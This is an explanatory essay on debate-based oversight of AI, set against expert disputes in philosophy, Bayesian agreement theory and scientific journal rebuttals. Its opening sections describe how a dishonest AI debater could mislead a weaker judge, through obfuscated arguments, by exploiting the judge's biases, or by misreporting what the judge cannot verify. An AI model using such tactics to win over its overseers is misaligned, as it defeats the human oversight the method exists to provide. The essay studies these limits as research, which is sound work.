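# Do expert disputes converge under repeated written rebuttal, and what does that imply for debate-based oversight of AI?

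## What debate-based oversight assumes about argument

Scalable oversight is the area of AI safety research on supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check. Developers commonly train a model by having people rate its answers, which works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. Once the model produces proofs or software they cannot follow, the raters start to reward whatever looks right. One proposed remedy is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge who knows less than either of them decides which is right. Proponents hope that two systems trained to beat each other will expose each other's errors in terms the judge can understand.

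Debate-based oversight assumes that when two able parties rebut each other in front of a less able judge, the one defending the truth has an advantage. Human experts have rebutted each other in print for centuries, and quite often neither side changes its mind. Whether that record should worry anyone who wants to supervise AI by debate depends on what the method requires of an argument, and it requires less than agreement between the debaters.

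### The protocol

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, described the method as a game. In its simplest version it runs as follows:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner.
5. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's win is the other's loss, and each debater's training pushes it to maximise its own chance of winning.

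The judge follows an instruction in ordinary language, such as to choose whoever said the most useful true thing. The debaters can be two copies of one model that learns by playing against itself, as the strongest Go and chess programs did. After training, users can skip the debate and take the model's first answer, because a model that has learned under cross-examination should start with an answer it can defend.

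The game rewards the debater who persuades the judge and does not reward truth directly. The paper's central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", is supposed to tie persuasion to truth. If so, a lying debater should expect to lose to an opponent who points out the lie, and the best strategy for both is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. Irving and colleagues treated the claim as empirical. It could hold for some questions and judges and fail for others.

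"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice, the first debater, answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and at this point the judge would side with Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the judge would then side with her until Bob points out that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, Bob wins. The debate has followed a single path through a huge tree of possible points and counterpoints, so the judge never hears about the beaches, the flight times or the Alaskan summer.

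One path should be enough because each debater picks its moves knowing the rest of the tree. If Alice had a stronger objection to Bali than the passport, she would have used it, so the failure of her chosen objection is evidence that the others would have failed too. Similarly, an amateur can judge a game between two professional Go players by counting the score at the end, without understanding most of the moves. The inference depends on the debaters' skill. If Alice overlooked her best objection, the judge learns little about Bali from the failure of the one she used.

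An example from arithmetic shows how much debate can help a weak judge. Suppose Alice claims that there are 7 prime numbers between 1 and 16, when there are 6. She has to split her claim in half, and says there are 4 primes from 1 to 8 and 3 from 9 to 16. Bob says the second half is false. Alice splits that half into 1 prime from 9 to 12 and 2 from 13 to 16, and Bob again picks the second half. She splits it into 1 prime from 13 to 14 and 1 from 15 to 16. Bob picks the last pair, and Alice has to say that 15 is prime. The judge, who until now has only checked sums such as 4 + 3 = 7, divides 15 by 3 and gives Bob the win. Had Alice started with the true count, Bob would have had no false half to point to. For a range of about a million numbers, the same procedure takes twenty rounds, and the judge still tests only one number.

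Irving and colleagues generalised the point using complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the question. Working alone, this judge can solve problems in the class P. By checking a proposed solution, it can solve those in NP, whose solutions are easy to verify. Each further round of debate adds a layer of the form "Alice has a statement such that, whatever Bob replies, ...". With polynomially many rounds and perfect debaters, the judge can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This class includes perfect play in any board game of limited length. They offered this as an analogy and did not expect practical systems to reach this limit.

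In the prime-counting game, Bob has to know which half is false, so he must be able to count the primes himself. The 2018 theory assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), a theoretical paper, covers debaters with limited computation. When a problem has a protocol of the kind the paper defines, the debater arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff, even if it can only use strategies that run within a set time. This result doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, which both debaters may suspect are wrong although neither can find the flaw.

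The one formal experiment in the 2018 paper used handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier trained to recognise digits from a handful of pixels. Two debating programs saw the full image, one named the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. Shown six random pixels, the judge picked the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. These comparisons somewhat overstate the benefit of debate, because the judge chose among ten digits when the pixels were random but only between two in the debates. A harder version gives a fairer comparison, because the dishonest debater did not have to commit to a digit in advance and won whenever the judge guessed wrong. The honest debater won 74.4% of the time with six pixels and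 59.7% with four, which is still better than the judge did with random pixels. In both versions, the programs could choose which pixels to show but could not lie about them.

Irving and colleagues tried debates in ordinary language with human judges only informally, and they listed several worries about them. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. Many real questions require adding up a lot of weak evidence, but a debate narrows to one point. They also worried that a debate might not settle, with each new statement swinging the judge to the other side right up to the end, and said this would mean the method was not working.

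In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) argued that nobody knew whether people are good enough judges for debate, and that only experiments could settle the question. They described debate as an amplifier. It may help a judge who corrects a bias once someone points it out to reach better answers than they could alone, but if the judge welcomes support for that bias, the debaters have a reason to supply it. Irving and Askell therefore suggested that debate helps above some threshold of judging ability and does harm below it, though they called this model an intuition and noted that the threshold might vary from question to question.

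They had also tried a few debates between human experts, on questions in theoretical computer science, with lay judges. In the first, the judge, who had been present throughout, misunderstood the question and picked the lying debater. The honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking, so never corrected the mistake. In the second debate, they let a judge ask questions. The first debate is a single anecdote and proves little, but it is useful because the honest side lost even though the liar hadn't found a clever argument.

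### Agreement, consensus and a correct verdict

Expert disputes and AI debates look alike on the page, and it is tempting to read the results of one straight into the other. The trouble is that an exchange of arguments can succeed in three separate ways:

- The disputants come to agree.
- The wider field comes to agree, whatever the disputants themselves go on believing.
- An onlooker who has to pick a side ends up closer to the truth.

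Debate-based oversight needs only the judge to be right, and its rules discourage the debaters from agreeing once they have taken opposite sides. In the holiday example, Alice proposes Alaska and her opponent counters with Bali. If Alice then says "wait, no, Hawaii", she loses, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that this is unnatural in a human discussion, where both sides learn as they go, but they were interested in the end of training, when each debater should already be using its best argument.

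Convergence, meaning that the disputants' views move closer together, is neither necessary nor sufficient for a debate to lead to the right answer. A jury can reach the right verdict even if the lawyers disagree as much at the end of the trial as they did at the start, and colleagues can talk each other into the same mistake. Entrenchment, where disputants keep or harden their views during the exchange, is just as ambiguous, because it may mean that the arguments are bad or only that the disputants have reasons not to give way. A field can also reach consensus, rightly or wrongly, while its most prominent disputants never agree.

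The three outcomes also differ in how easy they are to measure. Published statements and surveys show whether disputants and fields have come to agree. Judge accuracy is the share of debates in which the judge picks the correct answer, so measuring it requires ground truth, a correct answer that the experimenters know independently of the debate. Irving and Askell pointed out that people would most want to use debate on questions with no other source of truth, where nobody can check whether it worked. They suggested starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge does not. Later researchers did this by, for instance, hiding a text from the judge and letting the debaters quote from it.

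### When exchange should produce agreement

Even if agreement is not the goal, people who still disagree after a long exchange of arguments may be reasoning badly. This idea draws on a well-known theorem. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proves that if two people have the same prior beliefs, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge between them, those probabilities are equal, even if the two have seen quite different evidence.

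Both conditions are demanding. A shared prior means that the two people would have assigned the same probabilities to everything before either saw any evidence. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. Just knowing each other's probabilities is not enough. In Aumann's four-state example, one person's probability is 1/2, the other's is 1/3, and each knows the other's. They can still disagree because the second person is unsure whether the first knows the 1/3.

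The proof starts with the set P of possible situations that the two have in common knowledge. Alice's evidence divides P into cells, which are groups of situations she cannot tell apart. If it is common knowledge that her probability for the event is q₁, it must be q₁ in every cell, and therefore q₁ across P. Bob's evidence divides P differently, but the same reasoning applies to his probability, q₂, so the probability across P is also q₂. The event has only one probability across P, so q₁ = q₂.

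Aumann illustrated the idea with a coin of unknown bias, where every possible bias is equally likely at the start. Two people each privately toss it once. One sees heads and gives a probability of 2/3 that the next toss will land heads, and the other sees tails and gives 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. Agreement takes longer if neither knows how many tosses the other has had. Someone who saw three heads and a tail would also say 2/3, so neither can tell from the other's number what the other saw. Each then has some reason to give their own tosses more weight, and they need further announcements to reach agreement.

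Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, considered two people who share a prior and can each distinguish only finitely many situations. They showed that if the two take turns announcing their probabilities for an event, and revise them after each announcement, they will reach the same probability in a finite number of steps.

In a small example, the world is in one of nine equally likely states, numbered 1 to 9. From her evidence, Alice can tell only which of the groups {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {7,8,9} contains the true state. From his, Bob can tell only which of {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} and {9} contains it. Each knows how the other's states are grouped. They are discussing the claim that the state is either 3 or 4, which is false because the true state is 1.

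| Announcement | Why | What both can now rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: 1/3 | One of her three states, 1, 2 and 3, makes the event true | 7, 8 and 9, where she would have said 0 |
| Bob: 1/2 | Two of his four states, 1 to 4, make it true | 5 and 6, where he would have said 0 |
| Alice: 1/3 | Her three states are all still possible | 4, where she would now have said 1 |
| Bob: 1/3 | Only 1, 2 and 3 remain for him | Nothing more |

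Alice says 1/3 throughout, and Bob changes his number because she repeats hers. If she had been looking at {4,5,6}, hearing 1/2 from him would have made her certain. Because she stays at 1/3, Bob can rule out {4,5,6}, and he moves to 1/3 too. Neither then has any reason to move again.

Alice and Bob agree on a probability of 1/3 for an event that is false. Neither has made a mistake, since 1/3 is the right probability for anyone who knows only that the state is 1, 2 or 3, and Bob's move from 1/2 to 1/3 brought him closer to the truth. If the true state had been 3, they would have seen the same evidence and made the same four announcements, but the event would have been true and the same move would have taken Bob further from the truth. A reader of the exchange therefore could not tell from their convergence whether the event was true.

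In this example, Alice and Bob would have reached the same 1/3 by showing each other their evidence, but exchanging opinions doesn't always lead to the same answer as sharing evidence. A review of the 1982 paper on GreaterWrong gives an example in which two people each roll a fair die in private and estimate the probability that the rolls match. Both say 1/6 before rolling and 1/6 afterwards. Their agreement is common knowledge, yet if one of them read out their roll, the other would know for certain whether the rolls match. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that such cases are rare in a mathematical sense. If the dice are even slightly uneven, with a different probability for each face, the other person can work out the roll from the announced probability. This mostly helps ideal reasoners, who can draw exact conclusions from tiny differences in a stated probability. People who want to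 pool what they know are better off stating their reasons, which arguing in writing at least lets them do.

A long stalemate does not show that somebody is being unreasonable. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that, for any number of rounds, one can construct a case in which two ideal reasoners repeat the same conflicting estimates until the final round and then agree. Four decades later, their *Rational Dialogues* (2023) showed that almost any finite sequence of alternating opinions could open a conversation between two perfectly rational people with a common prior. The only exception is when one speaker claims complete certainty and the other does not immediately agree. In one constructed case, both speakers repeat 1/4 and then move to 3/4. In another, an expert stays at 3/4 while the listener repeats 1/4 and then agrees with the expert.

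These are existence proofs, with probabilities chosen to produce the desired conversation. They give no reason to think that any actual dispute between scientists is of this kind. But they do mean that an onlooker cannot conclude that either party was irrational just from a record of who believed what, and when, and has to examine the arguments.

Aumann was cautious about applying the theorem to real people. The economist John Harsanyi had argued that differences in probability should come only from differences in information, which amounts to saying that rational people share a prior. Aumann observed that people who respect each other's opinions nevertheless "disagree heartily", which could count as evidence against Harsanyi, but he did not think it conclusive. Each party might suspect the other of a systematic bias. The psychologist Amos Tversky had also suggested to him that people may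 disregard information that is unpleasant or does not fit what they already think. Tversky's explanation matters for written disputes because a rebuttal is unpleasant information almost by definition.

### The same reports, read differently

Even without such bias, people can fail to agree if they differ over how far to trust a source. Suppose a drug company reports that its drug is safe, and two readers start at even odds that it is. The first thinks the report is three times as likely if the drug is safe as if it is unsafe. The second thinks companies with something to hide are keener to issue reassurances, so the report is twice as likely if the drug is unsafe. Under Bayes' rule, each reader multiplies their starting odds by their ratio, so the first reader's odds that the drug is safe become 3:1, or 75%, and the second's become 1:2, or about 33%.

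Suppose a second report of the same kind arrives, independent of the first. The first reader triples their odds again, to 9:1, or 90%. The second reader halves their odds again, to 1:4, or 20%. The gap between them, which was zero at the start and 42 percentage points after the first report, is now 70 points, even though both have read all the evidence and followed the rules of probability. More reports from the same source would widen the gap further.

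This does not contradict Aumann's agreement theorem. The two readers had the same prior on whether the drug is safe, but the theorem requires a common prior on everything, including how reports come about, and the readers differed on that from the start. Real disputes can easily violate this condition. Experts who agree on what a study found often disagree about whether its method could have detected anything else, or whether the researchers were careful.

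Even unlimited evidence may not solve this problem, although a reader can learn about the source as well as the claim. *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) models two people who have different priors and are uncertain how to interpret the signals they receive. If each person's uncertainty is wide enough to allow for every possible interpretation, they can see the same endless sequence of signals and still end up with different beliefs. They can even be certain in advance that this will happen. The data alone cannot rule out either "the claim is true and the source is good" or "the claim is false and the source is misleading", so each person's initial view of the source continues to affect what they believe about the claim.

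Disputants who differ in this way may still have good reason to keep writing. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, showed that when two people start from different priors but agree on what the evidence would mean, each expects more informative evidence to bring the other, on average, closer to their own starting view. Suppose Alice gives a claim 80% and Bob gives it 20%, and they are about to see a test that is right three times in four. Alice gives a 65% chance to a positive result, which would move Bob to about 43%, and a 35% chance to a negative one, which would move him to about 8%. On average, she expects him to end up at about 31%. By the same calculation, Bob expects her to fall from 80% to about 69%. Both enter the next round expecting the other to move toward their view, but at most one of them has the right probabilities,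 so their confidence is not a sign that the dispute is about to end.

### How rivals can inform a judge without agreeing

Debate-based oversight can still work, because a judge can learn from two people who will never persuade each other. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1985 working paper; *Rand Journal of Economics*, 1986), the economists Milgrom and Roberts asked when a decision maker can rely on parties who care only about influencing the decision. In their setting, the decision maker can verify whatever the parties disclose, so a party can withhold information but cannot fabricate it.

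A judge who hears from only one interested party can guard against being misled by being suspicious. If the judge knows what the party could have disclosed and which decision it wants, the judge can treat every omission as bad news. Silence then hurts the party as much as the worst disclosure would, so the party gains nothing by hiding information. Milgrom and Roberts found that a judge this sophisticated and well informed may not need competition between parties. Competition is not generally enough to protect a judge who is neither, because two parties who both benefit from hiding the same fact will both hide it.

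Debate informs a judge better when the parties' interests are sharply opposed. Suppose both sides have read the same file of documents, each of which helps one side or the other. If each side produces the documents that help it, the judge sees the whole file without having to guess what is missing or work out anyone's motives, and neither side has to concede anything. This is the strongest argument for debate as a method of oversight. The debaters know more than the judge and want opposite verdicts, so their opposition brings out information that the judge would otherwise need to have already.

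Debate-based oversight depends heavily on the documents being genuine. In *Competition in Signaling*, Vaccari (2022) modelled two rivals who both know the truth and can misreport it, with a penalty that rises with the size of the lie. Misreporting occurs in every equilibrium (stable pattern of play). In some equilibria the decision maker still learns enough to choose correctly every time, but Vaccari showed that these rest on implausible beliefs about what a rival's unexpected behaviour would mean. In the more plausible ones, the decision maker learns the truth only some of the time. The rivals are most honest when one option is far better than the other. On close questions they are more likely to give conflicting reports, so that the decision maker knows at least one is false. An earlier result had favoured adversarial court procedure, in which two sides present their cases, over inquisitorial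 procedure, in which the court investigates for itself, provided that information is fully verifiable. Vaccari showed that without full verifiability the ranking can reverse.

Adding advocates doesn't reliably help either. Kartik and colleagues found that when disclosing verifiable information is costly, one party's disclosure can reduce another's incentive to disclose, and a decision maker can be worse off with more parties.

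How much of an AI debate a judge can verify depends on the subject. In the digit experiment, the judge could verify every pixel, and in the prime-counting game, the sums and the final number. In a debate about a long document, the judge can rely on the quoted passages if the set-up guarantees that they are real, but it doesn't guarantee the debaters' interpretations of them. In a dispute about whether a scientific method is sound, or how much weight an expert's word deserves, a non-expert may be able to check very little. Irving and colleagues recognised this limit in their original proposal, with the example of a coin toss that both debaters have seen and the judge has not. If nobody shows the judge the coin, the judge will learn nothing about the result, however long the debaters argue.

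## Philosophers' views in 2009 and 2020

Philosophers rebut each other in print as part of their work, and many of their disputes have run for decades. The philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed the field in 2009 and 2020 through PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work. Comparing the two surveys gives a rough check on whether repeated written argument brings experts' views closer together.

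### The two surveys

In November 2009, 931 philosophers from 99 departments in North America, Europe and Australasia answered 30 multiple-choice questions, such as whether there is a god and whether the mind is physical. They could accept a view, lean toward it, or give some other answer, for instance that the question was too unclear. In autumn 2020 Bourget and Chalmers repeated the 30 questions and added 70 more. They invited a much broader group of 7,685 philosophers around the world, and 1,785 completed the survey.

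The two groups differ, so the full 2020 results are a poor measure of change since 2009. To measure that change, Bourget and Chalmers used only the 648 respondents from 100 departments chosen in much the same way as the original 99. They also separately compared the answers of people who had responded both times.

They measured change by "swing", which is an answer's relative strength in 2020 minus its relative strength in 2009. PhilPeople, the site that hosts the results, defines an answer's relative strength as its percentage minus the average percentage for all the answers to that question.

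Support for classical logic, the standard textbook system, fell from 51.6% in 2009 to 39.8% in 2020, while support for non-classical logic rose from 15.4% to 17.0%. This is a swing of 6.7 points towards non-classical logic, which went from 18.1 points below the average of the two to 11.4 points below it, but its own support grew by only 1.6 points. Most of what classical logic lost went to "other", which here includes people who skipped the question or endorsed both answers. Some of the swing may come from the 2020 form, which made it easier to endorse both.

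That was the second-largest swing across comparable departments. The largest, 7.5 points, was away from invariantism, the view that the standard for "knowing" something is the same in every context. The most popular answer changed on two of the 30 questions. Among people who answered both times, most swings were under 2 points. The largest was 5.9 points, toward letting a runaway trolley continue down a track with five people on it rather than diverting it to a track with one.

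Bourget and Chalmers thought the small swings tended to confirm the common impression that philosophers rarely change their views. That may be true, but swing measures only net change. If fifty respondents gave up a view and fifty others adopted it, the swing would be zero even though a hundred people had changed their minds.

A field's views can also shift without persuasion. Comparable departments swung 4.3 points toward accepting a priori knowledge, which does not depend on experience, while philosophers who answered both surveys moved 1.5 points the other way. Bourget and Chalmers attribute much of this difference to younger philosophers who had not taken the first survey. On this question, new arrivals seem to have changed the field's view more than argument did.

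### Newcomb's problem

The surveys do not record which arguments respondents had read, so it helps to follow one dispute in detail. The physicist William Newcomb devised a puzzle about rational choice that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. As Schmidtz and Wright (2008) describe it in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, a player faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1 million or nothing. The player may take only the opaque box or both boxes. A predictor with an excellent record has already put the $1 million in the opaque box if it expected the player to take only that box, and has left it empty if it expected the player to take both.

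Nozick presented the puzzle as a clash between two principles that both look sound. The first is to choose the option with the higher expected payoff, given what each choice indicates about the opaque box. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking only the opaque box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. Taking one box has the higher expected payoff as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. The second principle, dominance, is to choose an option that does better whatever the facts are. The million is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and either way the player who takes both boxes gets $1,000 more.

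Nozick wrote that almost everyone finds the answer to Newcomb's problem obvious, but that people divide about evenly over what it is, and many think the other half are being silly (quoted in *Newcomb's problem* on Kris Yotam's wiki). In the basic exchange, as Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* describes it, one-boxers point out that people who take one box tend to end up rich, and two-boxers reply that the predictor has chosen to reward irrational people, which is no reason to leave $1,000 behind once the boxes' contents are fixed.

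Nozick also tried an analogy in which a gene causes both a terrible disease and a tendency to choose an academic career. Someone who would rather be an academic can't avoid the disease by becoming an athlete, because they either have the gene or they don't. This seems to favour taking both boxes, since the choice is only a symptom of something already fixed. But Nozick admitted in a footnote that the example was not fully satisfactory. Preferring the academic life should be as strong a sign of the gene as choosing it, so people who know their preference learn nothing more from their choice. A one-boxer can say that Newcomb's predictor is different because it forecasts the choice itself.

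The puzzle is also hard to dismiss as science fiction, because a version of the prisoner's dilemma has the same structure. Two prisoners who think alike are each offered $1,000, and each receives $1 million only if the other turns down their own $1,000. Each prisoner's choice is good evidence of what the other will do, but has no effect on it.

The two principles grew into rival theories. Evidential decision theory favours the act that would be the best news about the outcome, while causal decision theory considers only what the act causes. Later writers added a third, logical decision theory. According to *Newcomb's Problem* on the Alignment Forum, an agent following this theory decides as though it were choosing the output of its own decision procedure. The prediction depends on the same output, so the agent takes one box. Nozick returned to the problem in 1974 and 1993.

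In 2020, 31.2% of the philosophers who answered the question on Newcomb's problem favoured one box, 39.0% favoured two, and 30.2% gave another answer. These percentages, from PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, exclude 714 respondents who skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer. The swing since 2009 was half a point across comparable departments and zero among people who answered both times.

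Decision theorists are much more likely than other philosophers to choose two boxes. Leaving aside "other" answers, 22.7% of them chose one box, compared with 46.1% of everyone else. People who study the arguments closely may find the case for two boxes stronger, or two-boxers may be more likely to become decision theorists. The survey data cannot separate these explanations. The same problem arises in the philosophy of religion, where 78% of specialists are theists, compared with 17% of other philosophers, and where the faith plausibly often came before the specialization.

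### Why the arguments rarely settle anything

Chalmers (2014), in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, argued that philosophers have not achieved "large collective convergence to the truth" on the big questions of philosophy. He defined the big questions as those philosophers regard as big at the start of a period, and convergence as the increase in agreement on their answers by the end of it. Convergence is large if it matches what mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists achieve on their own big questions over the same time. Chalmers first argued that philosophers have converged less than scientists. If so, they have also converged less on the truth, unless scientists have mostly been agreeing on falsehoods.

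In 2009, the only view in the survey with more than 80% support was that there is an external world and that scepticism about it is mistaken. On 23 of the 30 questions, the leading view had less than 60%. Since a single survey cannot show a trend, Chalmers also compared two old lists of problems. He counted about ten of the 23 problems that David Hilbert set mathematicians in 1900 as clearly solved and seven as partly solved. Philosophers had not reached universal agreement on any of the problems in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), and had come close on almost none. Two lists are weak evidence about whole disciplines, and Chalmers acknowledged that the surveys needed to properly test his claim, going back a century or two, do not exist.

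His explanation is more useful here than the comparison. Mathematicians and scientists can often start from premises that nearly everyone accepts and reach surprising conclusions. Philosophers arguing for a strong conclusion almost always need some premise that an opponent can reject without much embarrassment. The usual result is what Chalmers called "sophisticated disagreement", in which each side learns what else it has to believe to keep its position, abandons the crude versions, and goes on defending the rest. Newcomb's problem fits this description well, since two-boxers have come to accept that they will predictably end up poorer, and one-boxers that they will leave behind $1,000 they could have taken.

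Peter van Inwagen, a philosopher whom Chalmers quotes at length, is more pessimistic. He calls disagreement in philosophy "pervasive and irresoluble". He says that physicists also disagree about the newest questions in their field, but they have a large body of settled theory and philosophers have almost none. In another essay, excerpted in Stafforini's *quotes disagreement*, he asks how philosophers can be justified in their views when equally able colleagues know all the same arguments and reject them. Aumann's theorem does not make such disagreement irrational, because it assumes a shared prior and philosophers may not share one. Chalmers replied that a good argument can give one person knowledge even if their peers reject it, but he conceded that a community this divided cannot be said to know the answer collectively.

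### Replies to the pessimists

One reply is that philosophers do agree about which views fail. Van Inwagen and Chalmers both allow this, and both give the example of the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. Edmund Gettier attacked it with cases in which a person has good reasons for a belief that is true only by luck. A standard example is someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock. But even this agreement is weaker than its reputation, since 23.6% of those who answered in PhilPeople's 2020 results accepted or leaned toward the theory. Among epistemologists, who specialise in the theory of knowledge, the figure was about 20%, leaving aside "other" answers. Ruling out wrong answers would still help an onlooker if there were only a few to choose from, but in philosophy a revised version of a defeated view is usually available.

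Another reply is that philosophy's successes end up in other fields. Physics, psychology, logic, linguistics and economics all grew out of philosophy, and people stop calling a question philosophical once researchers can answer it decisively. Chalmers accepted much of this, but noted that it explains the lack of convergence rather than denying it. Some of the old questions also stayed open after the new fields formed. Psychologists, for example, have learned a great deal about the mind without settling how it relates to the body. The history also doesn't explain why no method has yet settled the questions that remain.

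A related objection is that "big questions" are big partly because they are open, so a list of them will always show disagreement. This is a fair criticism of the 2009 figures alone, and it is why Chalmers's definition fixes the list at the start of the period. The comparison with 2020 uses a fixed list, though eleven years is a short time in philosophy. Daniel Stoljar has a better version of the objection, which Dellsén, Lawler and Norton summarise in *Would Disagreement Undermine Progress?* He argues that philosophers largely settled many earlier big questions, but that successor questions now go by the same names. There has been more than one "mind-body problem", for example. If he is right, Chalmers's verdict on Russell's list may confuse old problems with their successors. Testing this would take a careful history of each question, which the two surveys don't provide.

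Some philosophers reject consensus as a goal. Helton (2024), in *Viewpoint Convergence as a Philosophical Defect*, imagines two large communities of philosophers, each lasting for centuries. In one, nearly everyone agrees on the fundamental questions and argues only over details. In the other, no answer holds for long. Helton finds it obvious that something is wrong with the first community, and thinks the second might be ideal. The intuition has some appeal, but centuries of stable agreement also suggest dogma, and it is hard to tell whether readers are reacting to the agreement or the dogma. Helton herself allows that the defect could be closed-mindedness rather than agreement. But someone who has to act on an answer cannot aim for permanent disagreement.

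Smith (2024), in *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress*, gives a more troubling reason not to prize consensus. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, a large majority is very likely to be right. With 101 such independent voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time if each voter is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. Smith argues that on many questions there is no good reason to think philosophers are more likely than not to be right, because people tend to find evidence more convincing when it supports what they already think, and intelligence does not protect them from this. His argument leaves open whether philosophers are right more or less than half the time, but if nobody knows which, their agreement is poor evidence of the truth.

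Dellsén and colleagues take a middle position. They argue that philosophers could be making progress even as they disagree more, but that the disagreement makes it hard to tell which steps are progress.

### Convincing a neutral listener

Van Inwagen has proposed a test for philosophical arguments that closely resembles AI debate. According to the summary of his lectures in the Gifford Archives' *The Problem of Evil and the Argument from Evil* (2002), an ideal proponent presents the argument to an audience that is neutral about its conclusion, while an ideal critic points out every weakness. The argument fails if the proponent cannot convince the audience, however long the debate lasts. He chose a neutral audience because he doubted that any argument for a substantive philosophical conclusion could convert a determined opponent, however rational. He concluded that all such arguments fail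 with a neutral audience too.

Fischer and Tognazzini (2007), in *Exploring Evil and Philosophical Failure*, replied that this standard is still too demanding. They held that an argument has some success if it leaves a neutral listener who has heard both sides somewhat more inclined to accept its conclusion. Chalmers likewise thought that an argument might move an agnostic observer even if a committed opponent would deny a premise. He added that disagreements among actual philosophers reveal little about how ideal listeners would respond, because people are so far from ideal.

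An experimenter could test whether arguments move neutral listeners by showing the arguments about Newcomb's problem to people who had never heard of it and counting how many changed their answer. The count would measure persuasion but not the listeners' accuracy, because philosophers have not agreed on the right answer. Treating the majority view among specialists as correct would favour two boxes, but the same rule would count atheism as an error, because most specialists in the philosophy of religion are theists.

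Some disputes may not have a right answer. *What is the Point of Persistent Disputes?* distinguishes several ways in which a long dispute can be pointless. The two sides may mean different things by the same words, both may be right by different standards, neither may be right, or one may be right for reasons the other cannot grasp. Persistence alone does not prove that a dispute is pointless, and the paper describes a long controversy about mathematical functions that was settled. But a judge who has to name a winner will name one in every case, and on a question like Newcomb's problem there is no agreed answer to check the verdict against.

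## Comments and replies in scientific journals

Written rebuttal might settle more disputes among scientists than among philosophers, because scientists can test their claims against data. Many journals have a standard format for rebuttals, in which a critic publishes a comment on a paper and the original authors usually publish a reply. Readers can then compare the two as a judge would in a short debate, although unlike a judge, they don't have to read either.

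### How authors answer their critics

*Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines* (Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues, 2022) examined the 15 journals with the highest impact factors in each of 22 disciplines, 330 in all. Of these, 207 accepted critiques of papers they had published, including all 15 in clinical medicine but only two in mathematics. Many set tight limits. *The Lancet* gave letter writers two weeks and 250 words, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* gave them three weeks and 175 words.

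The team then drew 2,066 research articles from 2018, almost always ten from each journal that accepted critiques. Only 39 of them (1.9%) had a critique linked from the article's web page, and those 39 had 58 critiques in total. The original authors replied to 44 of the critiques, and in 41 of the replies they maintained that their core claims were unchanged. Two critiques led to a published correction.

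The critiques were mostly slight, so the 41 out of 44 replies that conceded no core claim are weak evidence that authors are stubborn. Half of the critiques ran to 251 words or fewer, 51 of the 58 contained no new data or analysis, and the most common complaint was about interpretation. Few authors would give up a conclusion over critiques like these, and many may have been right not to. Hardwicke and colleagues did not assess whether the replies were justified. They also asked only about core claims, so an author who admitted a real mistake in one table could still count among the 41. And because 35 of the 58 critiques came from clinical medicine, we can infer little about how physicists or economists reply.

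If authors nearly always stand by their conclusions, a reader learns almost nothing from seeing them do so in a given case. Suppose, for illustration, that authors stand firm 95% of the time when the critic is wrong and 90% of the time when the critic is right. A reader who starts at even odds and sees the authors stand firm should put the chance that the critic is wrong at 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%. To do better, the reader has to follow the arguments in the reply.

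### Later papers mostly cite the original alone

A field might accept a criticism even if the criticized authors never do. In *Is economics self-correcting?*, Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer (2025) looked for signs of this in the *American Economic Review*, a leading economics journal. Their 2023 working paper of the same name gives the details. Between 2010 and 2020 the journal published 56 comments on 53 earlier papers, and the original authors replied to 37 of the comments. These comments are much more substantial than letters to a medical journal, because referees review them and most rest on a reanalysis that tests whether the original result holds up.

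The three economists reasoned that if economics corrects itself, later authors should either cite the comment alongside the paper or cite the paper much less. Later authors did neither. After a comment was published, the paper it criticised averaged 74 citations a year and the comment averaged seven. No comment received more than 40% as many citations as the paper it criticised. In 46 of the 56 cases, the paper's annual citations were higher after the comment than before it. The original authors also rarely cited the comments. They cited their own criticised papers in 190 later articles, and only 22 of those also cited the comment.

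Some comments confirm most of a paper or dispute only a side result, so it may be reasonable to ignore them. Ankel-Peters and colleagues therefore read every exchange and rated whether anyone citing the paper should also cite the comment. The pattern held for the comments they rated as essential. In 40 papers with enough years of data, they found a weak sign of correction: the citation trend changed significantly after the comment in 23, but citations then declined significantly in only five. Citations to the 20 most cited criticised papers followed much the same course as citations to other papers from the same journal issues.

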